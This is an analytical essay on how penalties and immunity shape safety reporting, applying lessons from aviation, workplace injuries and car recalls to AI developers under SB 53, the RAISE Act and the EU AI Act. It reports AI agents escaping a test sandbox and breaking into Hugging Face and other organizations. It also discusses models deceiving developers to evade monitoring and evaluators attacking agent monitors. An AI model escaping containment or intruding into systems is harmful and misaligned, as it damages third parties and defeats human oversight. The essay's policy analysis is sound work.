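The fire that killed two brothers at BP's Toledo refinery followed a near miss three years earlier, and GM's engineers heard about stalling cars long before the recall. Warnings like these are an easy way to find a fault, but many reach a company only if an employee speaks up. The report can become evidence against the employee, a colleague or the company. Arlen's argument that strict liability discourages companies from auditing themselves applies to individuals too. If reporting a mistake makes punishment more likely, a harsher punishment gives people more reason to keep quiet.

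### Three Dutch air traffic controllers

The aviation industry's usual answer is "just culture", a policy of punishing gross negligence and deliberate violations but not honest mistakes. Its supporters often cite a near collision at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in December 1998, when the pilots of a Delta Air Lines plane had to abandon take-off in low visibility after seeing a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway. Prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers. A court fined two and acquitted the third. In November 2002, an appeal court found all three guilty but imposed no punishment.

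Moxon reported in *Flight International* that the prosecution led to a 50 percent fall in controllers' incident reports, a figure he attributed to the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol. The figure is probably based on counts in the *Safety Evolution Guide*, where CANSO, the trade association for air traffic control, describes the practices of the Dutch agency, LVNL. Reported incidents caused by air traffic control fell from 45 in 2000 to 36 in 2001 and 26 in 2002, then rose to 27 in 2003 and 45 in 2004.

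Reports fell 42 percent from 2000 to 2002, but the counts are small. If the underlying rate had not changed and reports arrived independently, chance would produce this much variation between years about 5 percent of the time. The counts also start more than a year after the near collision, so there is no baseline from before the case. Fewer reports could mean that controllers made fewer mistakes, although CANSO's guide says they were reporting only "comfortable" incidents.

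Most of the fall in reports came before the appeal verdict in November 2002, although LVNL (2024) has told other agencies that reports "tumbled" after the 2002 convictions. SKYbrary's *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998*, an entry in an online aviation safety reference, links the fall to the years of legal proceedings, which fits the counts better. A pending case may well frighten people more than its outcome. The recovery is harder to reconcile with the argument for legal immunity, because reports had returned to 45 two years before Dutch law began to protect people who made them.

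In his master's thesis, *What is the Relationship between the increased use of the Penal Code*, Houtman (2009) looked for the same effect among pilots. Houtman, a former aviation police officer who had moved to LVNL, the Dutch air traffic control organisation, asked two Dutch airlines whether criminal investigations after accidents had reduced reporting. One of the investigations ended with pilots being sentenced. Neither airline had seen reports fall as a result, though one said there might have been an effect that its figures did not show.

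Houtman also interviewed pilots, controllers and others. They gave several reasons for not reporting, such as shame and inconvenient procedures, and seldom named fear of prosecution as the main one. They did report incidents that cockpit or radar recordings would reveal anyway. Houtman still concluded that tougher prosecution makes some people less willing to report. That is plausible, but the effect looks smaller and less consistent than one would expect from the 50 percent figure.

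The Schiphol case is also weak evidence about prosecuting companies, because the defendants were individual staff who had made a mistake at work. According to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Report on the Aviation Symposium* (2024), LVNL was angry because it thought prosecutors should have charged the organization instead. Charging LVNL would have left controllers with less to fear personally, but it might have given their managers a reason to discourage reports.

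### Denmark's reporting law

From 2001, Denmark promised immunity and confidentiality to aviation staff who reported incidents. GAIN, an international network for sharing aviation safety information, reports that air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. All 15 earlier reports concerned losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer than the rules allow. Controllers reported 40 to 50 of those in the first year, so the like-for-like increase was about threefold. Most of the other reports covered kinds of incident that controllers had not been reporting before.

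Threefold is still a large increase, but immunity was only one of several changes that could have caused it. Denmark's *Implementation of a mandatory, confidential and non-punitive reporting system for civil aviation* (2003), a paper for an international conference, explains that the same law made it illegal not to report. The air traffic agency also briefed every controller and set up a department with six investigators and recording specialists, who told people what came of their reports.

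According to the paper, pilots' reports rose by more than 75 percent, but from an unusually low level. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by an official at the Danish regulator, explains that freedom of information law forced the regulator to disclose the contents of reports in 1997. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level. If pilots' reports followed that pattern and stayed low until 2001, a 75 percent increase would have brought them to only 88 percent of their 1996 level.

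The earlier fall followed publicity, not a prosecution, so confidentiality may matter as much as immunity. If so, a government that abolished criminal liability but published every report could still receive few reports.

More reports improve safety only if somebody acts on them. In 2002 the Danish regulator noticed many reports of aircraft entering or nearly entering runways without permission. It began a safety campaign that autumn and traced the problem mainly to leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout. Recorded cases in private aviation rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell every year to 9 in 2006. The campaign may first have taught pilots to recognize the problem and then reduced it. But the regulator was counting reports, so part of the decline could have come from pilots losing interest in reporting.

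The European Union adopted similar protections in a regulation that has applied since November 2015. Reports in its central database rose from just over 200,000 in 2015 to 291,458 in 2019, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2020). The accident rate fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights after the regulation took effect, whereas the Commission's model predicted no change without it. But the Commission accepted that it could not separate the effect of reporting from that of other safety measures. Eleven countries had also failed to designate a body to enforce the protections, and the regulation introduced new reporting duties alongside them. The regulation is therefore a poor test of whether immunity prevents accidents.

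### Injuries that employers hide

South Korea's statistics appear to miss many workplace injuries. *Mining Hidden Knowledge About Illegal Compensation for Occupational Injury* compares the country's 2014 figures with those of other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Only 0.53 percent of Korean workers had a recorded non-fatal injury, compared with an average of 2.7 percent, yet Korea had the highest death rate. If Korean workers were hurt at the average rate, about four in five non-fatal injuries went unrecorded.

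Countries define injuries differently, so the true share is uncertain, but there is other evidence of concealment. The Korea Economic Institute describes a 2016 report which found that many companies covered up accidents to avoid fines and inspections, leaving workers to use national health insurance for treatment. *Topic Modeling of Social Networking Service Data on Occupational Accidents in Korea* found that illicit agreements between workers and employers were one of three main themes in social media posts about accidents.

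These findings do not show that harsher punishment increases concealment. *Association between the safety climate and occupational injury in the Korean working population* notes that Korean employers also hide injuries to keep their insurance costs down. They would have that motive even without fines. *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms* points to the same combination of few recorded injuries and many deaths in Japan, Taiwan and Singapore, so Korean penalties are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

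The 2014 gap also predates SAPA by eight years. SAPA could have increased concealment, because it requires executives to prevent accidents from recurring, and a recorded injury can later help prove that the company had a warning. But Park and colleagues found no significant fall in recorded injuries at the companies that SAPA covered. A large increase in concealment should have reduced recorded injuries, unless actual injuries were rising at the same time. A better test would check whether the use of ordinary health insurance for job-related injuries rose more at those companies than elsewhere.

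### When punishment encourages disclosure

A threat of punishment suppresses reports only if reporting is riskier than silence. American prosecutors charged GM and Toyota with deception, which made silence riskier. The injury rates reported by very large American factories jumped after OSHA issued fines for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s, which is the best evidence that penalties for failing to report can increase reporting.

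South Korea also punishes concealment, though not very heavily. *Coupang, affiliates found to have committed 205 workplace safety violations* (Jung, 2026) describes inspections of 105 sites run by the online retailer Coupang and its affiliates. Inspectors found 25 missing or late accident reports, and the ministry expected to impose fines of about 170 million won in total, or roughly $5,100 per report. Inspectors also opened criminal investigations into two suspected cover-ups. In one, a worker withdrew a compensation claim after inducements that included a settlement payment.

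A company that hides something for long enough may escape punishment. Investigators found that after a Coupang warehouse worker died in 2020, the chief executive at the time told staff to "make sure there is no record that he worked hard". The labour ministry recommended against charges because the legal deadline had passed. Officials also doubted that they could prove criminal concealment, since the company had reported the death.

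Confidentiality can also protect companies that deserve punishment. Danish passengers can read anonymized annual summaries but cannot find out which airline had the most near misses. In the Netherlands, prosecutors meet the aviation industry four times a year to discuss, among other things, which incidents might count as gross negligence. According to LVNL, there have been no prosecutions in commercial civil aviation for more than ten years. That could be because nobody was grossly negligent, or because the arrangement made prosecutors too sympathetic to the industry.

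### Protecting reports without protecting recklessness

The Danish law is meant to make staying silent riskier than reporting. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), people who report an incident within 72 hours are immune from prosecution and discipline, unless the incident involved an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. People who fail to report can be fined. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller keeps the immunity only by reporting it too. Since either might report first, both have a reason to report promptly. The rise in Danish reports is evidence for the rules as a whole, but how much each one contributed is unknown.

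Under Dutch law, prosecutors cannot use a safety report as evidence against the person who wrote it, but they can use it against others. They also need a judge's permission to obtain data from a company's internal safety investigation. Similar protection would let an engineer report a dangerous part without fear of self-incrimination, while the company could still face charges. The company might then discourage engineers from reporting, so they would also need protection against dismissal. The Dutch report counts recovered before the law changed, so they cannot show whether it works. Switzerland could provide a comparison. The aviation magazine *Flying* reports that controllers' and pilots' unions have accused the country of letting safety reports trigger prosecutions.

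Another option is to separate safety investigators from the police, so that witnesses can explain a mistake without helping to convict themselves. The separation can fail when both need the same evidence. Houtman notes that after a Turkish Airlines plane crashed near Amsterdam in 2009, Dutch safety investigators and prosecutors both claimed the flight recorders. In Italy and France, judicial authorities have seized wreckage and kept safety investigators away from it. These disputes show why the law needs to settle who gets access first, but they don't show how much more witnesses say when the police are not involved.

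Immunity would probably do less to encourage reporting by a carmaker than by an air traffic controller, because a carmaker that reports a defect also has to pay for a recall. Suppose the recall would cost $100 million and the fine for the defect would be $10 million. If the company stays silent, there is a 20% chance that it will have to pay both, plus a penalty for concealment. That penalty would have to exceed $440 million to make reporting cheaper, on average, than staying silent. Waiving the $10 million fine for companies that report would lower the threshold only to $390 million. Raising the chance of discovery to 50%, without any immunity, would lower it to $110 million.

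Whistleblower awards are one way to raise that chance. From 28 January 2027, South Korea will pay people who report violations of workplace safety law, according to 김 (2026) in *산재 은폐 신고하면 최대 500만원…연간 포상금 횟수 제한 안 둔다*. The labour ministry plans to pay 50,000 won for minor violations, 500,000 won for serious hazards and up to 5 million won (about $3,800) for deliberate offences such as hiding an accident. Anyone will be able to claim, as often as they like. Construction companies fear many trivial or malicious reports about large sites, and the ministry has promised to screen them out.

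The scheme has no results yet. The top award may be too small for an employee who expects to lose their job for reporting, but it could appeal to former employees and passers-by. If recorded injuries rise after January and deaths do not, that would suggest employers are hiding fewer accidents.

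## The penalties AI developers face

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, must also report safety failures. A developer that fails to do so in California, or in New York from January 2027, risks only a civil penalty too small to matter to a large company. The European Union's law allows far larger fines. None of the three laws creates a crime or penalizes executives personally, so a prosecutor would have to rely on older laws against fraud, hacking or homicide.

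| Law | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents; make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, with incident reports due within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State attorney general and Department of Financial Services |
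| EU AI Act | Test models; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

### State laws with small penalties

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it. A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of property damage. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon such as a biological one, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful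 human oversight, or evade control.

Each company writes its own framework, so it also decides how easy the framework is to break. A developer can clearly breach a promise to stop training at a particular test result, but it can hardly breach a promise to consider appropriate measures.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if the incident puts somebody in imminent danger. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If a model broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer, the developer would probably not have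 to report it.

The law protects safety staff who warn the authorities and keeps their reports out of public records, but it offers them no reward. Its penalty clause covers only developers above the $500 million threshold. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the clause sets no civil penalty if they don't.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market in November 2026, according to the Associated Press. California's maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.00006 percent of that, equivalent to a 57-cent fine for someone with $1 million. The attorney general could allege many violations, but a thousand would cost the company at most 0.06 percent of its value.

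An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, originally required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, so an individual who lied in a certificate could have gone to prison. The bill's sponsor removed the perjury penalty in August 2024, and the governor vetoed the bill the next month.

New York also amended its RAISE Act in March 2026, cutting the penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and for later ones from $30 million to $3 million, and delaying enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The firm's earlier briefing, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, notes that private citizens cannot sue under the act. However, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act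 for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so the duties may become stricter even if the penalties stay the same.

### Larger fines in Europe

The EU's maximum fine changes from €15 million to 3 percent of worldwide turnover once that turnover passes €500 million. A developer with revenue of $50 billion could owe up to $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

To fine a developer for breaking the rules, the European Commission has to show that it did so intentionally or negligently, which is much easier than proving fraud. The Commission can also fine a developer that withholds information or refuses access to a model. If a model poses a serious risk, the Commission can require its developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the market, which could cost the developer more than the fine.

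The EU AI Act's duties to assess risks and report serious incidents began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026. The act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service.

### AI agents that hacked other organizations

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software, and broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had directly instructed the models to do this, according to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026). Anthropic soon disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations during cybersecurity tests.

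The European Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information in October, after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

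Bloomberg's sources thought the breaches could amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research. Some lawyers doubt that the act covers them, because both happened during tests. The Commission's case would be stronger if the companies were testing models already on sale, since the exemption for testing covers only the period before release. Both breaches also appear to predate 2 August, which could give the companies another defence against fines.

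A criminal case in the United States would face a different obstacle, because the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent. A person who knowingly broke into Hugging Face in this way would have committed a crime under the act, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). But "no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face", according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. American companies are criminally liable for what their employees and agents do, but an AI agent is not an agent in that legal sense. Prosecutors would probably have to find an employee who intended the model to break in.

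Negligence is easier to argue. According to the Mondaq briefing, OpenAI had deliberately turned off safety filters and run models with hacking abilities in an environment that failed to contain them. Legal experts told the Independent Tribune that more frequent breaches could make it easier to argue that a developer should have foreseen the next one. By the same reasoning, a developer that repeated the test with no better containment might be reckless. Recklessness would still not satisfy a hacking law that covers only intentional access, but it could matter for a homicide charge if somebody died.

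In September 2026 a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI under California's computer crime statute, which also allows civil claims. Since January, California law has barred defendants from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

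Losing that defence may not decide the case, because the nonprofit still has to show that OpenAI "knowingly" accessed a system or caused access to it under the computer crime statute. The rule applies only to civil claims, so it does not help a prosecutor prove a guilty mind.

Prosecutors would have an easier case against a developer that lied about a breach. Wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison, and lying to federal officials usually carries up to five. Neither offence requires a death, and both apply to individuals. Misleading investors about safety can be securities fraud, and the risk grows when a company sells shares to the public, as Anthropic now has. SB 53 also prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but violations carry only its small civil penalty, and reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

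As in the GM and Toyota cases, these laws deter lying about a known danger more than failing to look for one.

### Criminal inquiries over chatbots

Florida is trying to hold a developer responsible for a user's crime. In April 2026, its attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a shooting that had killed two people at Florida State University a year earlier. He did so after prosecutors read the gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder" (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI denied responsibility and said it had volunteered information to the police.

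Florida law treats anyone who aids or counsels a crime as equally guilty of it. But an accomplice normally has to intend the crime, and it is hard to imagine that anyone at OpenAI intended a shooting. Manslaughter through culpable negligence would not require that intent, but prosecutors would have to show that somebody at the company recklessly disregarded a danger to life, and that this caused the deaths despite the gunman's own decision to shoot.

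The investigators subpoenaed OpenAI's policies on threats of violence and its organization charts for three dates, including the day of the shooting. They may therefore be looking for people who knew of the danger, either to charge them or to build a case against the company.

Florida has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for deceptive business practices. The complaint accuses them of hiding serious risks and suppressing safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office. Because the suit names Altman personally, consumer law may apply to an executive whom the AI statutes don't cover.

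A federal judge returned the case to state court in September (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month, Uthmeier requested an emergency order to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). The court appears not to have ruled on the request by early December. If granted, the order could cost OpenAI far more than any penalty in SB 53. Texas has filed a similar suit against the company and Altman (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

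A coalition of 42 state attorneys general is also investigating OpenAI (Stan 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). In June it demanded documents about advertising, health data, children, elderly users and models' tendency to flatter people, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard 2026). These are consumer protection questions, so the states could win large settlements without reducing the risk that an agent escapes from a test.

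French prosecutors have investigated the social network X and its chatbot Grok, developed by Elon Musk's company xAI. The suspected offences include spreading sexual deepfakes and denying crimes against humanity, the latter after Grok posted false claims about the gas chambers at Auschwitz. Investigators searched X's Paris offices in February 2026, and prosecutors summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews that April. Executives summoned this way have not been charged, but they could personally face charges.

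### Self-driving cars as a precedent

Self-driving cars were killing and injuring people before AI agents were hacking companies, so the cars are the closest guide to how American law treats harm caused by an autonomous system.

In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but the software was not designed to account for pedestrians away from a crossing and never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's original emergency braking system for whenever its own software was driving, and had cut the staff in each car from two to one.

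The person in the car, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. A county prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Her inattention was a cause of the crash, but convicting her did not penalize the decisions about software and staffing that had left one distracted person as the only safeguard. If an AI agent causes a death while nobody is watching it, prosecutors may not even have an operator to charge.

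Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by GM, faced a criminal charge for a false report about a crash, not for the crash itself. In October 2023 another driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. She survived. Cruise's report to NHTSA left out the dragging.

In November 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. It had already accepted a $1.5 million civil penalty from NHTSA. California's vehicle regulator had suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash. In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. Cost and competition contributed to that decision, but losing permission to operate did more damage than the criminal fine.

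The case is also weak evidence against the idea that prosecuting GM had lasting effects. GM's agreement over misleading the same regulator had ended only five years before the Cruise crash. But Cruise had separate managers, few of whom had lived through the ignition switch affair.

Private lawsuits have produced much larger sums. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash that killed a young woman and badly injured her boyfriend. The driver had been using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and was reaching for a phone he had dropped. The jury assigned Tesla a third of the blame, and $200 million of the sum it had to pay was punitive damages. An expert for the plaintiffs had recovered crash data that Tesla said it could not find, much as the Melton family's experts exposed GM's altered switch.

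The award was about a quarter of 1 percent of Tesla's 2024 revenue, and Tesla said it would appeal. Two Californian juries had found for Tesla in 2023, so a developer could not assume it would lose such cases. But Tesla had reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement before the Miami trial, and the verdict gave it reason to expect later claims to cost more.

### Proposals for stronger powers

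Members of Congress have made three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined his own plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

| Proposal | Main approach | Notable details |
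|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Evaluation, with power to block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Approval before the release of an advanced model | Developers would need permission in advance |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Inspection by government evaluators inside companies, plus civil liability | Possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
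| Amodei's outline | Inspection, outside testing and power to block risky training | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next |

None of these relies mainly on criminal penalties. Approval and inspection let a regulator act before anyone is hurt and without proving what an employee knew. They would resemble the FAA's limit on Boeing's production more than Boeing's prosecution, and they would depend on evaluators being able to recognize a dangerous model.

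Of the four, only the SAFE AI Act includes new civil liability among its main measures. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which describes the Hugging Face breach well. A victim would no longer need to show that the developer meant the model to attack. But most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and it has only one Republican backer.

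Amodei's plan would bind both his own company and its competitors, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture". The objection is that rules shaped by a leading developer could protect it from smaller rivals. This is a reason to examine where the thresholds are set, although a rule that applied only to the largest developers would do little to keep small ones out.

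Uthmeier, by contrast, proposed a Florida law in September 2026 that would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). If legislators wrote the law to cover a company's failure to control its model, prosecutors could bring a case without finding a guilty employee. But if it punished developers even when they had been careful, it could discourage them from looking for failures, as Arlen's analysis of strict liability predicts.

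## What the evidence implies for enforcement against AI developers

The studies of mines and workplaces suggest that raising the chance of detection deters safety failures better than raising ordinary fines. That finding applies to AI only if somebody can inspect developers. An inspector can spot an unguarded saw in one visit, but a model's tendency to deceive people may show up in only a few of millions of transcripts, all of which belong to the developer.

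### Evaluators as inspectors

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun letting outside evaluators work in their offices. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has six employees at Anthropic. They use company equipment, and their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). For an assessment published in November, METR's staff spent eleven weeks there. They put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people's hours, held about 15 interviews, and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

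METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, which is about as often as American inspectors must visit an underground mine. Its staff can also look for hidden faults. In March 2026 it reported that one employee had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and in October it published the results of a similar test at OpenAI. Both tests uncovered new vulnerabilities.

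OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Altman promised "employee-like access" in September 2026, and in November the company named four assessors (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). One of them, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, gets six weeks with a handful of models. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Apollo says OpenAI narrowed the project, which could prevent a definite finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

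Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them but is not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. At GM, the warnings about the ignition switch were spread across separate files and committees, so an evaluator who saw only the documents that GM selected would probably have missed them.

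The company being evaluated partly controls what evaluators can publish. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in set categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic also decides what falls into those categories. It redacted most of the evidence that evaluators had found most informative for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that the details could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions mean readers have to take METR's word for much of the result.

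Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full report. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Johnson's study of press releases suggests that publicity works when outsiders can act on it, and a heavily redacted report gives investors and customers less to act on.

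None of these evaluators can force a company to act. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. In November METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says those models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Mine inspections probably worked partly because inspectors could order repairs, so the evidence from mines supports outside evaluation only if companies act on what evaluators find.

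Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have a regulator's backing. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR lacks independence, staff and any authority that Anthropic could not revoke. Gyges is right about authority. On independence, METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, yet it has repeatedly criticized Anthropic's reports in public. Staffing could improve, since METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

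Inspectors may also become less effective as they grow familiar with a company. Medical device factories had more recalls after repeat visits from the same investigator, and evaluators who share an office with an AI developer for months could have the same problem. Rotating them between companies might help, but few people have the expertise, and developers may not want evaluators to carry secrets to a competitor.

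A law could give evaluators a right of access and let a regulator act on their findings. By 15 December 2026, Anthropic aims to publish a proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators.

### Fines and harm that nobody could pay for

The EU can impose much larger fines than American states, but even these may be too small. Suppose a developer with revenue of $50 billion gains $2 billion by releasing a model a month early without finishing its safety tests. The maximum EU fine would be $1.5 billion, so the early release would be profitable even if the fine were certain. If the chance of detection were 20 percent, the fine would have to exceed $10 billion to make the early release unprofitable on average.

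In *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, the companies that offended again paid penalties averaging 0.42 percent of their market value. For a company worth $1.75 trillion, that would be about $7.4 billion, nearly five times the maximum in this example. Some evidence suggests that very high fines work where ordinary ones fail, but none of it concerns companies this large.

Taking a model off the market could deter more. If a month's sales are worth about the same whenever they occur, a regulator could cancel the $2 billion gain without estimating it, by suspending the model for a month.

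No penalty imposed after a disaster is large enough if the harm exceeds what the company owns. Suppose a precaution costs $3 billion and removes a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that would do $10 trillion of damage. It prevents $10 billion of expected harm, so it is well worth the cost. But a company worth $1.75 trillion can lose no more than that, so the precaution spares it at most $1.75 billion in expected losses. The company would save money by skipping the precaution even if punishment were certain.

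A disaster that destroyed the courts or put an AI system permanently beyond human control could also leave nobody able to punish the developer. If its managers foresaw this, the threat of punishment would not deter them. To deter developers from taking these risks, the law has to penalize conduct before the harm occurs, such as skipping a test or failing to contain a model.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes doing this through private lawsuits. He argues for strict liability, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness, and for punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals that a developer was risking a catastrophe. He would also require developers to carry liability insurance.

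For example, a release might carry a 1 in 100 chance of an accident that does $100 million of harm, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm from the disaster is $1 billion. To make the developer pay for that risk when the smaller accident happens, a court would have to add $100 billion in punitive damages, because that accident happens only once in a hundred releases. The developer would then have a reason to prevent the disaster, even though nobody could collect damages after it.

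That award would be a thousand times the compensation. In 2003 the US Supreme Court indicated that awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, which would limit the punitive damages here to under $1 billion. A court might allow more by counting the harm that could have happened, but a jury would then have to estimate the probability of an unprecedented event. Legislators could set the amount by a formula instead, but they would face the same uncertainty.

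Compulsory insurance would give insurers a financial reason to check a developer's precautions before anyone is hurt, and to charge careless developers more. That could work well for cyberattacks, which are common enough for insurers to price the risk. But insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to set a premium, and their assets are limited too. Van Rooij and Brownlee found no conclusive evidence on whether lawsuits deter harmful conduct. Lawsuits can, however, expose faults that a company and its regulator have missed, as the Melton family's case against GM did.

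### Whom to charge

If a model breaks into another company's computer systems, prosecutors may find nobody who knew enough to be guilty. One engineer might have switched off the safety filters and another might have built the faulty sandbox, while the manager who approved the test might have known about neither. Knowledge of GM's faulty ignition switch was similarly divided among its committees. But the switch was a simple part whose weakness engineers could measure, whereas an AI developer may be unable to explain its model's behaviour even after the incident.

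Legislators can avoid this problem by making particular executives responsible in advance, as SAPA and the responsible corporate officer doctrine do and Steinbuch's proposal would. In some ways this approach suits AI better than it suits Korean building sites. There are few frontier developers, so their chief executives would know who was at risk, and prosecutors would have the resources to investigate every serious incident. Prison is also one of the few penalties that a company worth over a trillion dollars could not take on for its executives.

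SAPA's record is still discouraging. An AI developer could produce documents to protect its boss even more easily than Korean companies did, since its models can write a risk assessment in minutes. The acquittal of Sampyo's chairman also suggests that a founder could reduce the risk of conviction by leaving safety decisions to someone else.

Causation would be another obstacle, as it was in the first trial of Airbus and Air France. Prosecutors might find it even harder to prove that one more test would have stopped a model from doing something nobody predicted. Making it an offence not to run a required test would avoid this problem, because prosecutors would not have to connect the failure to any harm.

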